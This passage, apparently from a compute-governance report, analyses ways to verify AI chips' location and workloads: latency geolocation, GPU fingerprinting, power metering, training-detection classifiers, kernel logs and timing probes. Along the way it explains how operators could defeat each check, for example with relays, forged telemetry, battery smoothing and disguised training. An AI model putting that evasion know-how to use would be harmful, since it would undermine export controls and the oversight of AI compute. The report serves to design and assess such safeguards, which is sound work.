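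Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the location of their products for export audits, but as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, the company hasn't specified how audits will establish where a chip is. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported, from unnamed sources, that the feature would use the GPUs' confidential-computing capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes location estimates based on telemetry and network delay, and adds that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer.

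The location data described in Nvidia's documentation is weak evidence of where a chip is. The operator chooses the compute zone, and a public internet address only shows where traffic enters the internet. Someone in Shenzhen could rent a small server in Kuala Lumpur, route their traffic through it, and appear to be in Malaysia.

### Location from delay

Delay is harder to fake because nothing travels faster than light. In a vacuum light covers about 300 km per millisecond, and in glass fibre about two-thirds of that, or 200 km. If a trusted server sends a question and gets the answer back after t milliseconds, the signal has had to travel out and back, so the distance to the chip is at most:

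r = ½ × t × 200 km = 100t km

A reply after 1 ms therefore means the chip is within 100 km of the server. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and equipment adds delay.

The smuggling case in Malaysia shows how this could work. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 km from Guangzhou, so a chip in Guangzhou would need at least about 25 ms to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur over fibre. An answer after 3 ms would prove that the chip wasn't in China, but an answer after 30 ms would prove very little, because the chip might be in Guangzhou or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection. Since the owner can add delay but can't remove it, a regulator would have to require a quick answer and treat a slow one as a failure.

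With several servers, the chip must be where all their circles overlap. A distant server does little to narrow the area, so the verifier needs one near every approved site. The verifier must also allow for routes faster than fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly the speed of light, so an owner who built a private microwave link could put the chip up to 50% farther away without slowing the reply. A 1 ms reply would then show only that the chip is within 150 km of the server.

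Timing inside the server matters as much as the cable, because each millisecond of uncertainty about how long the chip takes to sign an answer adds 100 km to its possible distance. If signing normally took 50 ms but sometimes took 45 ms, the verifier would have to allow for the shorter time, and an owner might be able to move the chip 500 km farther away without being detected.

### Latency maps and RIPE Atlas

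*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tests delay-based location on rented GPUs and combines it with a way to recognise the chips without a device key. The method is meant for a cloud customer who has no administrator rights on the machine and wants to check that the provider has supplied the right one in the right place.

The researchers recognise a GPU by measuring how its parts are laid out. A GPU contains dozens or hundreds of small processing units called streaming multiprocessors, some of which sit closer to a given region of memory than others. A test program runs on one multiprocessor at a time, reads from different parts of memory and counts the clock cycles each read takes. This produces a table of delays, called a latency map, with a row for every multiprocessor. The researchers condense the map into a summary and publish hashes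 of it along with the network measurements, so that a verifier can check the calculation without a GPU.

The tests used five GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card and an RTX 5090 gaming card. The RTX 5090 ran at full load for six hours while the program recorded 358 maps. The typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles, and every map matched the first almost perfectly. The maps also showed the type of chip. On the B200, the multiprocessors fell into two groups of 74, one on each die, and reading memory on the other die took about 30 cycles longer.

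The program distinguished the RTX 5090 from the RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but those are different products. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that two chips of the same model have different maps. A registry of 100,000 identical accelerators would depend entirely on that claim to tell individual chips apart.

For location, the researchers first measured round-trip times from a GPU supposedly in Sofia to known points on the internet. The tightest circle they could draw from these measurements had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out nine false locations, such as Sydney and New York, but not Reykjavik. They had to use the network operator's identity and other routing evidence to exclude Reykjavik.

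The researchers got much better results by measuring in the other direction, from many places towards the GPU's server. They used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring probes with published coordinates, mostly hosted by volunteers. For the B200, 169 probes got an answer. One recorded a round trip of less than a millisecond, which was impossible at its distance, so the researchers discarded it. The other 168 placed the server within 44 km of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The nearest useful probe recorded a round trip of 0.79 ms, which puts the server within 79 km of it.

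For the V100, the nearest usable probe gave a circle of 298 km, and the location estimate was accurate only to 270 km. The estimate still excluded all 11 decoy sites, but these were distant cities, which are easy to rule out. Even a circle of 79 km may contain parts of two countries.

The discarded probe shows a weakness in using public landmarks to catch smugglers. Volunteers supply the probes' coordinates, and this probe's were evidently wrong by accident. A smuggler could host several probes near a hidden chip and register them in the approved city. For enforcement, the verifier would want landmarks it controls.

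A more basic problem with treating the 44 km as the location of the GPU is that the probes timed an open network port on the host, which answered without involving the GPU. The latency map reached the verifier separately. Hashing the two results into one certificate prevents anyone from changing them later, but it doesn't prove that they came from the same machine. An owner could leave an ordinary server in the approved building to answer the probes and supply a map from a GPU in another country.

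Alpay and Alpay argue that the latency map prevents this, because a substitute machine can't reproduce the map of the enrolled GPU. Their argument requires the timed answer to depend on the map, and in the experiment it didn't. They also describe no fresh challenge in the mapping program, so an owner could presumably store a good map and submit it again. They acknowledge that the method isn't tamper-proof and that a host can refuse to run the test. The method looks useful for checking a mostly honest cloud provider, and it needs nothing from the manufacturer.

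### Answering for another machine

The decoy server is an example of a relay. In the simplest version, a smuggler moves a registered chip abroad and leaves a cheap computer in its place. The computer forwards each challenge to the chip, then passes the signed nonce back to the verifier. All seven steps of the exchange succeed because the chip is genuine and the nonce is fresh. The only sign of the fraud is the extra travel time, which the verifier will miss unless it measures how long the signed answer takes to arrive.

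Relays can also make valid evidence appear to come from the wrong machine. A server with altered software could obtain a clean quote from a genuine GPU elsewhere and send it with invented power readings. Registering each chip under its own key limits this attack by preventing one GPU from signing as two, but it doesn't tie the power readings to the chip that signed the quote.

Distance-bounding protocols, which Brands and Chaum introduced in the 1990s, address the timing problem. The verifier sends a rapid series of random single-bit challenges, and the device answers each one immediately by combining it with a secret bit that it chose in advance. The device signs a record of the whole series afterwards, when speed no longer matters. A relay near the verifier would have to answer before the real device's reply could reach it, so it would have to guess every bit. With 30 challenges, its chance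 of guessing them all is less than one in a billion. An accelerator would need a way to answer such challenges quickly and predictably without interference from the host, and Nvidia's published claims include nothing like this.

A thief who has extracted the chip's key can put it in the decoy, which then answers locally without delay. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to prevent this by replacing the key with a fingerprint of the hardware. In their test, multiprocessors race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs slightly from chip to chip. A random number from the verifier, called a seed, determines which threads take part and how long each one waits. A new seed gives a new fingerprint, so the thief can't answer with a recording of an old one.

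The manufacturer or registry would run the test on every chip before sale, using many secret seeds, and store the results. Later, the verifier would send the chip an unused seed, time the answer, and compare the fingerprint with the stored one.

The researchers tested this on 24 H200 GPUs, running each of two seeds ten times per GPU, for 480 runs in all. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised accuracy to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. This is better evidence than Alpay and Alpay's for telling chips of the same model apart, but the sample is still tiny. In the example fleet, the single-run error rate of 1.2% would produce 1,200 mismatches a day. Tee and Happel haven't yet established whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts or changes of temperature.

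Timing is the harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made the test 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the chip, would gain about 29 ms. At 100 km per millisecond, the chip could then be 2,900 km farther away without the timing showing it, which is more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Guangzhou. The researchers recognise that someone might speed up the test, or simulate a chip well enough to answer without it. They suggest keeping different tests in reserve, so that an owner who has beaten the known ones can't be sure of beating the next. In its present form, the test seems better suited to confirming which chip is in a server than to proving where the server is.

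Creating the stored fingerprints also takes time. With one new seed a day for five years, and the eight reference runs per seed that the researchers used, registration would occupy each chip for nearly 12 hours. That is acceptable for chips that will run for years, but someone has to register them before the buyer takes possession and keep the results secret afterwards.

### The gap between checks

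A quote describes the chip only at the moment it signs. If the check came at the same time every day, an owner who had found a way to run altered firmware could run it for 23 hours, restart with the approved version, and pass. Fleet Intelligence's daily checks may be open to this, because the agent on the owner's server stores the address it fetches nonces from and so appears to start the exchange itself.

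Random timing makes it much harder to hide changes to many chips. Suppose the verifier challenges each chip at random, independent times, about once a day on average, and requires an answer before the owner could restart the chip. Someone who alters one chip for an hour has a 4% chance of being challenged in that time, but someone who alters 1,000 chips for an hour has a chance of about e^(−1,000/24), less than one in 10¹⁸, of escaping every challenge. A training run at the European threshold would need 290,000 chip-days on this fleet, far too many for an owner to fit between random checks.

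A signed reset count, like the one in a TPM quote, would show whether a chip had restarted since its last check. Fleet Intelligence collects the time of each server's last restart, but it gets this from the host's operating system.

Daily checks are probably frequent enough to track a chip's location. A smuggler wants to use the chip abroad for months, and the first check after the move will come back late or not at all, provided the verifier times the responses and they really come from the chip. Daily checks are not enough to monitor the chip's work, because even a perfect series of quotes doesn't show what the chip did in the hours between them.

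## Logging power and turning it into an estimate of compute

A chip draws electricity whenever it works, so a continuous power log covers the hours between attestation checks. An auditor can also convert the logged energy into an estimate of how many operations the chip did. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the power sensor and, more importantly, on the auditor's guess at how efficiently the chip was working.

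### Where to put the meter

| Place | What the reading covers | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor on the accelerator's board | One accelerator | The maker designs the sensor; the owner's software passes on the reading |
| Server's power supplies | Accelerators, processors, memory and fans | The owner, through the server's management controller |
| Rack or room | Dozens of chips or more, plus network equipment | The owner, unless an auditor installs a sealed meter |
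| Site connection | Everything, including cooling and lighting | Usually the electricity company |

The sensor closest to the chip gives the most specific reading, but the owner can alter that reading on its way to the auditor, as with Fleet Intelligence's telemetry. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that even the H100 has no sealed logging to prevent this. A meter that an inspector clamps around a rack's supply cable avoids this problem, but can't separate one chip's power use from that of its neighbours. The site meter is the hardest for the owner to alter, but it is the least specific and may miss part of the supply if the site has its own generators.

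### How accurate the built-in sensor is

Most modern Nvidia GPUs pass their supply current through small resistors and calculate the power from the voltage drop. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested these sensors on more than 70 GPUs, including ten A100s and ten H100s. They ran a program that switched each GPU between high and low power in a regular pattern, and compared that pattern with the readings from nvidia-smi, Nvidia's monitoring tool. They also measured about 20 of the GPUs with an external meter that took 5,000 readings a second.

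The A100 updated its power reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading averaged only the last 25, so it left out the GPU's power use during the other 75. The H100's "instant" reading had the same gap, while its default setting gave an average over one second. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU in one package, the reading covered only 20 of every 100 milliseconds, and the GPU's "instant" reading also included the CPU's power.

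The sensors also had calibration errors. Nvidia claimed an accuracy of ±5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found that the error grew with power draw and was usually within ±5%, or 35 watts on a 700-watt chip. Each card's error was almost perfectly consistent, so an inspector could check a card once against a good meter and then correct its later readings.

When the researchers measured nine ordinary programs by running each one once and accepting the tool's readings, the energy figures were wrong by 39% on average. Repeating the runs and correcting for the sensor's delays reduced this to about 5%. In a 90-day audit, the sampling gaps should mostly average out, unless the work repeats in step with the sensor. Calibration errors don't average out on a single card, though they may cancel across 100,000 cards unless a whole batch had resistors that were off in the same direction.

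More recent work tends to use a separate counter of total energy. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses it because the one-second average blurs short events. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that data-centre GPUs, including Blackwell server cards, have the counter, while workstation and consumer cards lack it. An auditor can take two readings 90 days apart and subtract them to get the energy used in between. But Yang and colleagues tested the power readings, not this counter, so their results don't show whether the counter has the same gaps. If it relies on the same resistors, it presumably has the same calibration error.

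### From energy to operations

The conversion is simple:

operations = energy × efficiency

Efficiency here means operations per joule. Each chip in the example fleet does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 700 watts, or about 5.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take 1.75 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 49 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Over 90 days the whole fleet uses 151 GWh.

The site is billed for considerably more energy than the accelerators use. *Position* (2026), a paper on the environmental footprint of open-source AI, estimates training energy as GPU-hours × average power × PUE. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. The formula leaves out the rest of the server. If processors, memory and networking add 40% to the accelerators' energy, and the PUE is 1.2, the 49 GWh becomes 82 GWh on the bill,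 and the fleet's total becomes 254 GWh.

An auditor who starts from the electricity bill has to work backwards through these assumptions. If the PUE were actually 1.1, the chips would have used about 165 GWh instead of 151. The difference is enough for 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly three times the European threshold for a training run.

Uncertainty about efficiency is much larger. The table shows how many operations the same 151 GWh could represent:

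| Assumption | Energy per operation (picojoules) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| The example: 16-bit numbers, 40% of peak speed | 1.75 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 30% of peak at the same power | 2.3 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% of peak at the same power | 1.4 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit numbers, at 40% of a doubled peak speed | 0.9 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| A100s (400 watts, peak 3.12 × 10¹⁴ a second), at 40% of peak | 3.2 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |

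The registry should identify the chip's generation, but the number format and utilisation depend on the software. Much of the variation in arithmetic per joule comes from moving data. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses figures of 0.52 picojoules per 16-bit operation on the H100 and 11.68 picojoules per bit moved to or from memory. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 360 operations. A chip does far more arithmetic per joule when it reuses each number many times, as in large matrix multiplications, than when it keeps fetching new ones.

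*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, looks at how far an operator could exploit this variation. It concludes that a power meter can only narrow the amount of hidden computing to a range, even if the auditor also checks the declared number format. An operator could declare inefficient work, run efficient work instead, and use the difference for hidden computing. If efficiency and background draw can vary freely within their ranges, more frequent power readings give no more information about total computing than the energy figure alone. The researchers suggest adding other evidence, such as locked clock speeds or tamper-resistant counters.

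Idle chips use power too. *Minos* (2026) gives an idle draw of about 170 watts for AMD's MI300X. If the example fleet's chips idled at that level for 90 days, they would use 37 GWh, which an auditor using the usual conversion would wrongly count as 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

### What an energy total can rule out

Energy is more useful for setting a ceiling on compute, because the fleet can't have done more operations than its energy would allow at the best possible efficiency. At 0.52 picojoules per operation, 151 GWh gives a ceiling of about 10²⁷ operations. That doesn't help for a fleet at full power, since 100,000 chips running at peak 16-bit speed for 90 days could do only 7.8 × 10²⁶. If the fleet used half as much energy, the ceiling would fall to 5.2 × 10²⁶, below the limit set by the number of chips.

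Power readings are therefore most informative when an owner claims that chips were off or lightly used. Suppose the owner declares that 40,000 of the chips were switched off for the 90 days, but used them to train a model. The chips would draw 28 megawatts and could do 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. With the overheads assumed above, the site would draw 47 megawatts more than declared, a difference that would be hard to attribute to cooling.

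A run at the European threshold is harder to find this way because it needs 4.9 GWh, or 3.2% of the chips' total energy, which is within the error of an uncalibrated sensor. If the owner hides the run inside a busy fleet by claiming that other work was less efficient than it was, the total energy may not change at all.

### Telling training from other work

A power trace can also show what kind of work a chip is doing. To train a neural network, a chip repeatedly runs the model forwards, works backwards to calculate corrections, and updates the weights. Inference, which means using a finished model, needs only the first of these steps.

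*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier trained on nine of Nvidia's built-in GPU readings, including power, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from laptop cards to the H100, H200 and B200. About 60% of the runs were training, a quarter were inference, and the rest were other work such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

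The classifier distinguished training workloads from all others with 98.2% accuracy, and it did well on GPU models that were missing from its training data. But it flagged 3% of the samples that weren't training, so a fleet of 100,000 chips doing only inference could produce about 3,000 false alarms in any half-minute. Monitoring for longer would remove random false alarms, but not those from a legitimate program that always resembles training.

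Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran across several GPUs, even when its training data had not included that disguise. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguises, which ran on single GPUs and were designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. These results assume that the owner can't forge the readings, as Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge, and they list a tamper-resistant sensor path and signed telemetry among the requirements.

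In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 to measure its power use without relying on the owner's software. The probe took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other computing, with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise, because it depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic and so draws less power.

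They also recorded 680 traces of disguised training. A classifier trained on other disguises caught at least 99% of the training under three of the four disguise methods. It caught 48% to 88% under the fourth, and adding a rule to detect the weight update raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. All the traces came from a single GPU, so the results may not carry over to other chips. Fitting a probe to every chip in the example fleet would be a huge job, so an inspector would more likely fit probes to a random sample.

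Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that classifying chips' work from measures like power was "likely difficult" against a well-resourced state. Experiments since then have been more encouraging, but small research teams devised the ways to disguise the work, and a state could spend far more on inventing new ones.

### Training's rhythm, and how batteries hide it

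When thousands of chips train one model, they compute together and then pause together to exchange results, roughly once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) relies on published measurements in which power drops by about 30% during each pause. If the whole example fleet trained one model, its draw would fall by 21 megawatts at each pause and then rise again. Inference also causes power swings because requests arrive in bursts, but those swings are irregular.

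Kimpson and colleagues tested whether they could detect this rhythm using a meter outside the operator's control. Their method splits the power trace into short frames, finds the prominent frequencies in each, and looks for one that persists while drifting slowly. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second, which rules out an ordinary billing meter that records energy every few minutes.

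Only one of the eight disguises tested, varying the amount of work in each cycle, worked well. In its strongest form it hid 73% of the five-minute samples. Training runs last much longer than that, and the researchers still caught 87% of them by combining a day of samples. In small-scale tests, an operator using the disguise also needed at least 93% more computing to train the model equally well.

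The main weakness is that every trace came from a simulated data centre. The training run used 90% of peak computing power in the basic tests and at least 20% in the others. A run at the European threshold, spread over 90 days on the example fleet, would use about 3%, so a site meter might well miss it and a rack meter would be better. The method also detects a cycle that work other than training can share. In tests on five such kinds of work, the classifiers labelled at least 97% of the traces as training. An alarm is a good reason to inspect a site but doesn't prove that it broke a rule.

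A battery between the chips and the meter could hide the rhythm by charging during the pauses and discharging during the computing, which keeps the load at the meter flat without slowing the training. Owners have an innocent reason to install one, since rapid power swings on this scale cause problems for the electricity grid. An inspector could counter this by putting a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, since its charging would follow the same rhythm. If the batteries are inside the racks, the meters must be too. Smoothing doesn't hide the total energy used, because the battery still has to be charged and loses a little energy each cycle.

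An auditor could not tell from any of these methods which model a chip was training. Two companies could train different models of the same size on the same type of chip and produce much the same readings at a rack or site meter, although readings from faster probes can reveal some details of a model's design.

### Checking the chips against a separate meter

A second meter, on the rack itself, makes it much harder to lie about power. Suppose a rack holds 72 chips that each draw 700 watts while their software reports 400. If the other equipment draws its usual 20 kilowatts, the reported figures imply a total of 48.8 kilowatts, but the rack meter would show 70.4. The owner would have to explain the 21.6-kilowatt difference.

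The auditor needs to know how much power the other equipment normally uses. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) shows how to work this out for a server with two Blackwell GPUs. Its method samples the GPUs' energy counters ten times a second and the server's total power once a second, then subtracts the power used by the GPUs, processors and memory from the total. The remainder covers fans, losses in the power supplies and other parts with no meter of their own. The total comes from the server's management controller, which the owner of a tracked fleet would control. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a more independent measurement, using a calibrated laboratory meter on all four power supplies of a server containing four H100s.

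Small amounts of under-reporting are harder to detect. If every chip in the fleet reported 5% less power than it drew, each reading would still be within the sensor's normal error, but the unreported energy would be enough for 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Calibrating a random sample of chips would expose this, because random sensor errors should fall on both sides of the true value, while these readings would all be too low.

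An owner could also report the correct energy total but lie about how the energy was used, by replaying the power log of an old inference job with the same average power while the chips train a model. The reported total would still match the separate meter's. To detect the lie, the auditor would have to compare the reported and metered power second by second, or have a record of the programs the chips ran.

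## Logging kernels and hardware counters

A record of the kernels a chip ran would expose a replayed power log. It would also let an auditor count operations directly instead of guessing how efficiently the chip worked.

A program that trains or runs a model does most of its arithmetic on the accelerator. For each kernel launch, the server's main processor queues a command that specifies the kernel, the data to use and the number of threads (copies of the kernel that run in parallel). The chip takes the command, spreads the threads over its multiprocessors and signals when they have finished. One training step of a large model can involve thousands of launches. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which runs on special circuits called tensor cores. Monfared and colleagues cite analyses in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the floating-point operations in large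 language models.

### What a log entry could hold

An entry of 64 bytes has room for seven fields:

| Field | Bytes | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | 8 | Matching the entry to the power log |
| Duration | 4 | Finding hours that no entry explains |
| Hash of the kernel's code, shortened | 16 | Recognising known kernels |
| Dimensions of the matrices | 12 | Calculating the number of operations |
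| Tensor-core instructions completed | 8 | Checking that calculation |
| Bytes moved to and from memory | 8 | Separating heavy arithmetic from data movement |
| Bytes sent to other chips | 8 | Finding chips that work on the same job |

Programmers already collect similar records to make their software faster. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) compares physics code on the GB200, H100 and A100, using a file of 666 kernel measurements. Each row gives the kernel's name, its launch settings and the counter values. The researchers could use the counters for busy clock cycles and completed instructions to work out how many cycles each tensor-core instruction took.

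The kernel's hash helps only if the auditor has a list of known kernels to compare it with. Any change to the code or the compiler produces a new hash, and developers often write their own kernels. AI agents now tune kernels too, and *Warpline* (2026) describes a tool that supplies such agents with measurements. An auditor would therefore keep encountering unfamiliar hashes. The instruction count is more useful because it doesn't depend on recognising the kernel. The auditor can also check it against the stated dimensions. If they imply 10¹² operations and the counter shows twice as many, the kernel did something else as well.

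The count may still differ from the figure a developer reports. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can increase the number of operations in a training run by as much as a third. A counter includes the repeated operations, but the usual estimate from a model's size leaves them out.

### How many entries there would be

Multiplying two square matrices with n rows gives n² results. Each result takes n multiplications and about n additions, so the total is 2n³ operations. For matrices with 8,192 rows, this is 2 × 8,192³, or about 1.1 × 10¹² operations. A chip in the example fleet does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would finish the kernel in about 2.7 milliseconds. If all its work had this form, the numbers would be:

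- Kernels per chip: about 31 million a day.
- Kernels across the fleet: about 3 × 10¹² a day.
- Log size at 64 bytes an entry: about 200 terabytes a day, or 18 petabytes in 90 days.

To hide a training run at the European threshold, the owner would have to leave about 9 trillion entries out of the kernel log. The chips would then appear idle at times when the power log showed them working.

An operator with billions of dollars' worth of chips could afford the disks to store 200 terabytes of logs a day. But many real kernels finish much faster than the one in the example. If the average kernel took 10 microseconds, the fleet would produce about 55 petabytes a day. That much data would be very hard to send to an auditor and even harder to check.

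The chip should therefore summarise its own log. Once an hour, it could total the operations, memory traffic and link traffic for each type of kernel, attach a hash of the full entries, and sign the result with its device key. At 4 kilobytes per summary, the fleet would send about 10 gigabytes a day. The owner would store the full entries for a while, and the auditor could request those from a few randomly chosen hours. If the owner had edited them, their hash would no longer match the hash in the signed summary. Rahman and Tajdari add that signed readings should include a nonce.

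The chip has to make the summary before the owner's software can change the numbers. If the server makes the summary, the signature proves only that nobody altered it afterward.

### What Nvidia's tools record

Nvidia's most detailed tool is Nsight Compute, which programmers use to find out why a kernel is slow. *Optimas* (2026) used it to collect more than 1,200 hardware counters. The tool can't collect everything at once, so it reruns each kernel to gather different measurements, as *KEET* (2026) explains. By default, it also fixes the chip's clock speed, which distorts the timings, according to *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026).

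Nsight Compute is far too slow for continuous monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari give an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300% for WAVE, an earlier monitoring proposal built on it. At 1,200%, a job that normally runs for 90 days would take more than three years.

Two lighter tools are better suited to logging. The CUDA Profiling Tools Interface (CUPTI) can record each kernel's name, start and end times, and number of threads. It doesn't record the matrix dimensions, so an auditor would have to infer them. It also runs inside the developer's program, which can switch it off or filter its output. Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reports averages for the whole chip, such as how busy the tensor cores are and how much data passes over NVLink, the connection between GPUs. An auditor could use these averages to estimate total operations, but not to identify individual kernels.

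Since Nvidia's attestation claims don't cover this data, CUPTI records and DCGM readings reach an auditor as ordinary files, which the owner can edit.

### Who could falsify the record

The same kernel count can be worthless or fairly strong evidence, depending on where it was made:

| Recording point | What it can record | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Kernels, plus the model's name and purpose | The developer |
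| Driver on the server | Launches that go through the driver | Anyone with administrator rights |
| GPU firmware | Counter totals, and possibly individual launches | The maker, or someone who gets altered firmware to run |
| Dedicated circuit | Operations the chip carries out | The maker or foundry, or someone who can alter the chip |

Only a log made by the application can show what the work was for, but the application's developer has the strongest motive to falsify it. Because a cloud company controls its servers, a log made by the driver protects the company against dishonest customers but does little to protect a regulator against the company.

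Trusted execution environments could make software logs harder to fake. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme by EQTY Lab, a company working on verifiable records of model training. Keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the software initially loaded, along with a session key. The session key signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check that the declared software ran in the declared environment. But the scheme can't stop the owner from running other software outside it, so the auditor still needs a way to account for every chip-day.

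Firmware is a better place for the log because a chip with secure boot runs only firmware that the maker has signed. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, and one of them has access to everything on the chip. A firmware update might therefore add logging to chips already in use, though only with Nvidia's help. An attacker with physical access could get altered firmware accepted by disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks the signature, though repeating the check makes this harder.

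Firmware may not be able to list every kernel. On Nvidia's GPUs, a program normally writes its commands into a queue that the hardware reads without involving the firmware in each launch. Firmware could more easily read the hardware counters at intervals and sign the totals, which would be enough for hourly summaries.

A dedicated circuit could count operations as they happen, without relying on firmware. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that scatters small security blocks across the chip, each with a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The blocks have no shared protective casing, so someone who opened the chip could attack them one at a time. The alternative is a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, as in the flexHEG design. Neither design exists as a product. The scattered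 blocks would require a chip redesign, while engineers could build the separate processor into new accelerators or add it to existing ones.

Retrofitted devices avoid the redesign but are easier to deceive. A card in a spare server slot could read the GPU's memory, but the data would pass through other components on the way, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled owner might substitute false readings. Confidential-computing mode currently blocks such access altogether. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a stronger candidate, because traffic between servers has to go through it and the buyer can sometimes choose a different manufacturer's card. It would still miss some traffic, because in the largest Nvidia systems dozens of GPUs in a rack exchange data over NVLink without using the network card.

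### Timing a chip's answers to puzzles

Monfared and colleagues look for signs of activity that don't depend on any of these recording points. They assume, without testing, that the H100 lacks sealed logging and that a privileged host (a server whose operator has full control of it) can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. They then ask what an outsider could learn if neither the server nor the GPU can be trusted.

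One way to detect other work on a GPU is to send it a puzzle and time the reply, which should take longer if another job is using the same parts of the chip. Researchers built four such probes and ran them alongside language models on two GPUs, an H100 and a T4, which is an older and much smaller chip.

The proof-of-work probe makes the GPU search for an input whose hash falls below a target, which has no known shortcut beyond trying inputs repeatedly. If the chip tries R inputs a second and each succeeds with probability p, the average wait is 1/(Rp). A job that takes up half of the chip's hashing capacity therefore doubles the average wait. Individual waits vary widely by chance, so the researchers recommend using at least 20 solutions per test. On the T4, a model with 1.1 billion weights caused a moderate delay, and a model with 7 billion caused a longer delay.

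The delay-function probe gives the GPU a chain of squarings, each of which needs the result of the one before. Extra processors can't speed up the chain, so the timings vary much less than with proof-of-work. A short proof lets the verifier check the answer without repeating the work. Running language models on the T4 slowed the chains noticeably. But the chains run on the chip's general-purpose circuits, so a job that mostly used the tensor cores might slow them less.

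For the matrix-multiplication probe, the H100 multiplied matrices with 32,768 rows, which takes 64 times as many operations as the 8,192-row example. To check the result without repeating the multiplication, the verifier picks a random vector and confirms that multiplying it by the claimed product gives the same result as multiplying it by the two original matrices in turn. A wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such checks. As the researchers expected, larger language models delayed the answers more, because they compete with the probe for the same tensor cores.

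The fourth probe tests whether the GPU's memory is free. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the H100's memory with random data. At an unpredictable moment, it sends a nonce, and the GPU must compute a hash that depends on the nonce and on scattered pieces of the data. If the owner has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 tests, this added more than 350 milliseconds. A signal can travel through fibre to the far side of the Earth and back in about 200 milliseconds, so the verifier can detect the slowdown even with a good deal of network delay. When the researchers loaded a model with 72 billion weights, some of the random data no longer fitted in the GPU's memory, and the answers slowed noticeably.

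In ten-minute tests, the three computing puzzles ran continuously and drew considerable extra power, and the proof-of-work and delay-function probes noticeably slowed the language models. The memory probe ran only at random moments, up to two minutes apart, and had a negligible effect on power and speed. Its main drawback is the memory it occupies, which would leave only 20 gigabytes of an 80-gigabyte H100 for legitimate work.

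The memory probe is most suitable for chips that an owner has declared idle, because on chips in normal use it would interfere with the work it was meant to monitor. A regulator could, for example, require 10,000 spare chips to hold random data and occasionally challenge them to prove they still hold it.

The researchers call their results statistical indicators and don't claim to prove what a chip computed. They set no thresholds for raising an alarm and give no rates for false alarms or missed cases. All the competing jobs were language models doing inference, so the experiments don't show whether the probes can recognise training. The method also accepts answers from another GPU of the same model, so an owner could have an idle chip solve puzzles for a busy one. Challenging every registered chip at once would keep the idle ones busy, but an unregistered chip could still help.

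### A gateway at the edge of the site

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's external connections instead of its chips. A gateway device on each connection would hash all incoming and outgoing data and give the hashes to the auditor, while the owner kept the data. The auditor could later pick a hash and require the owner to re-run the work in a secure facility to show that a declared job produced that data.

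The aim is to make undeclared work useless, because its results couldn't leave the site unnoticed. The gateway therefore has to stop the owner from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. An outgoing packet would go through these stages:

1. The gateway overwrites header fields that the sender can normally choose, such as port numbers, with random values.
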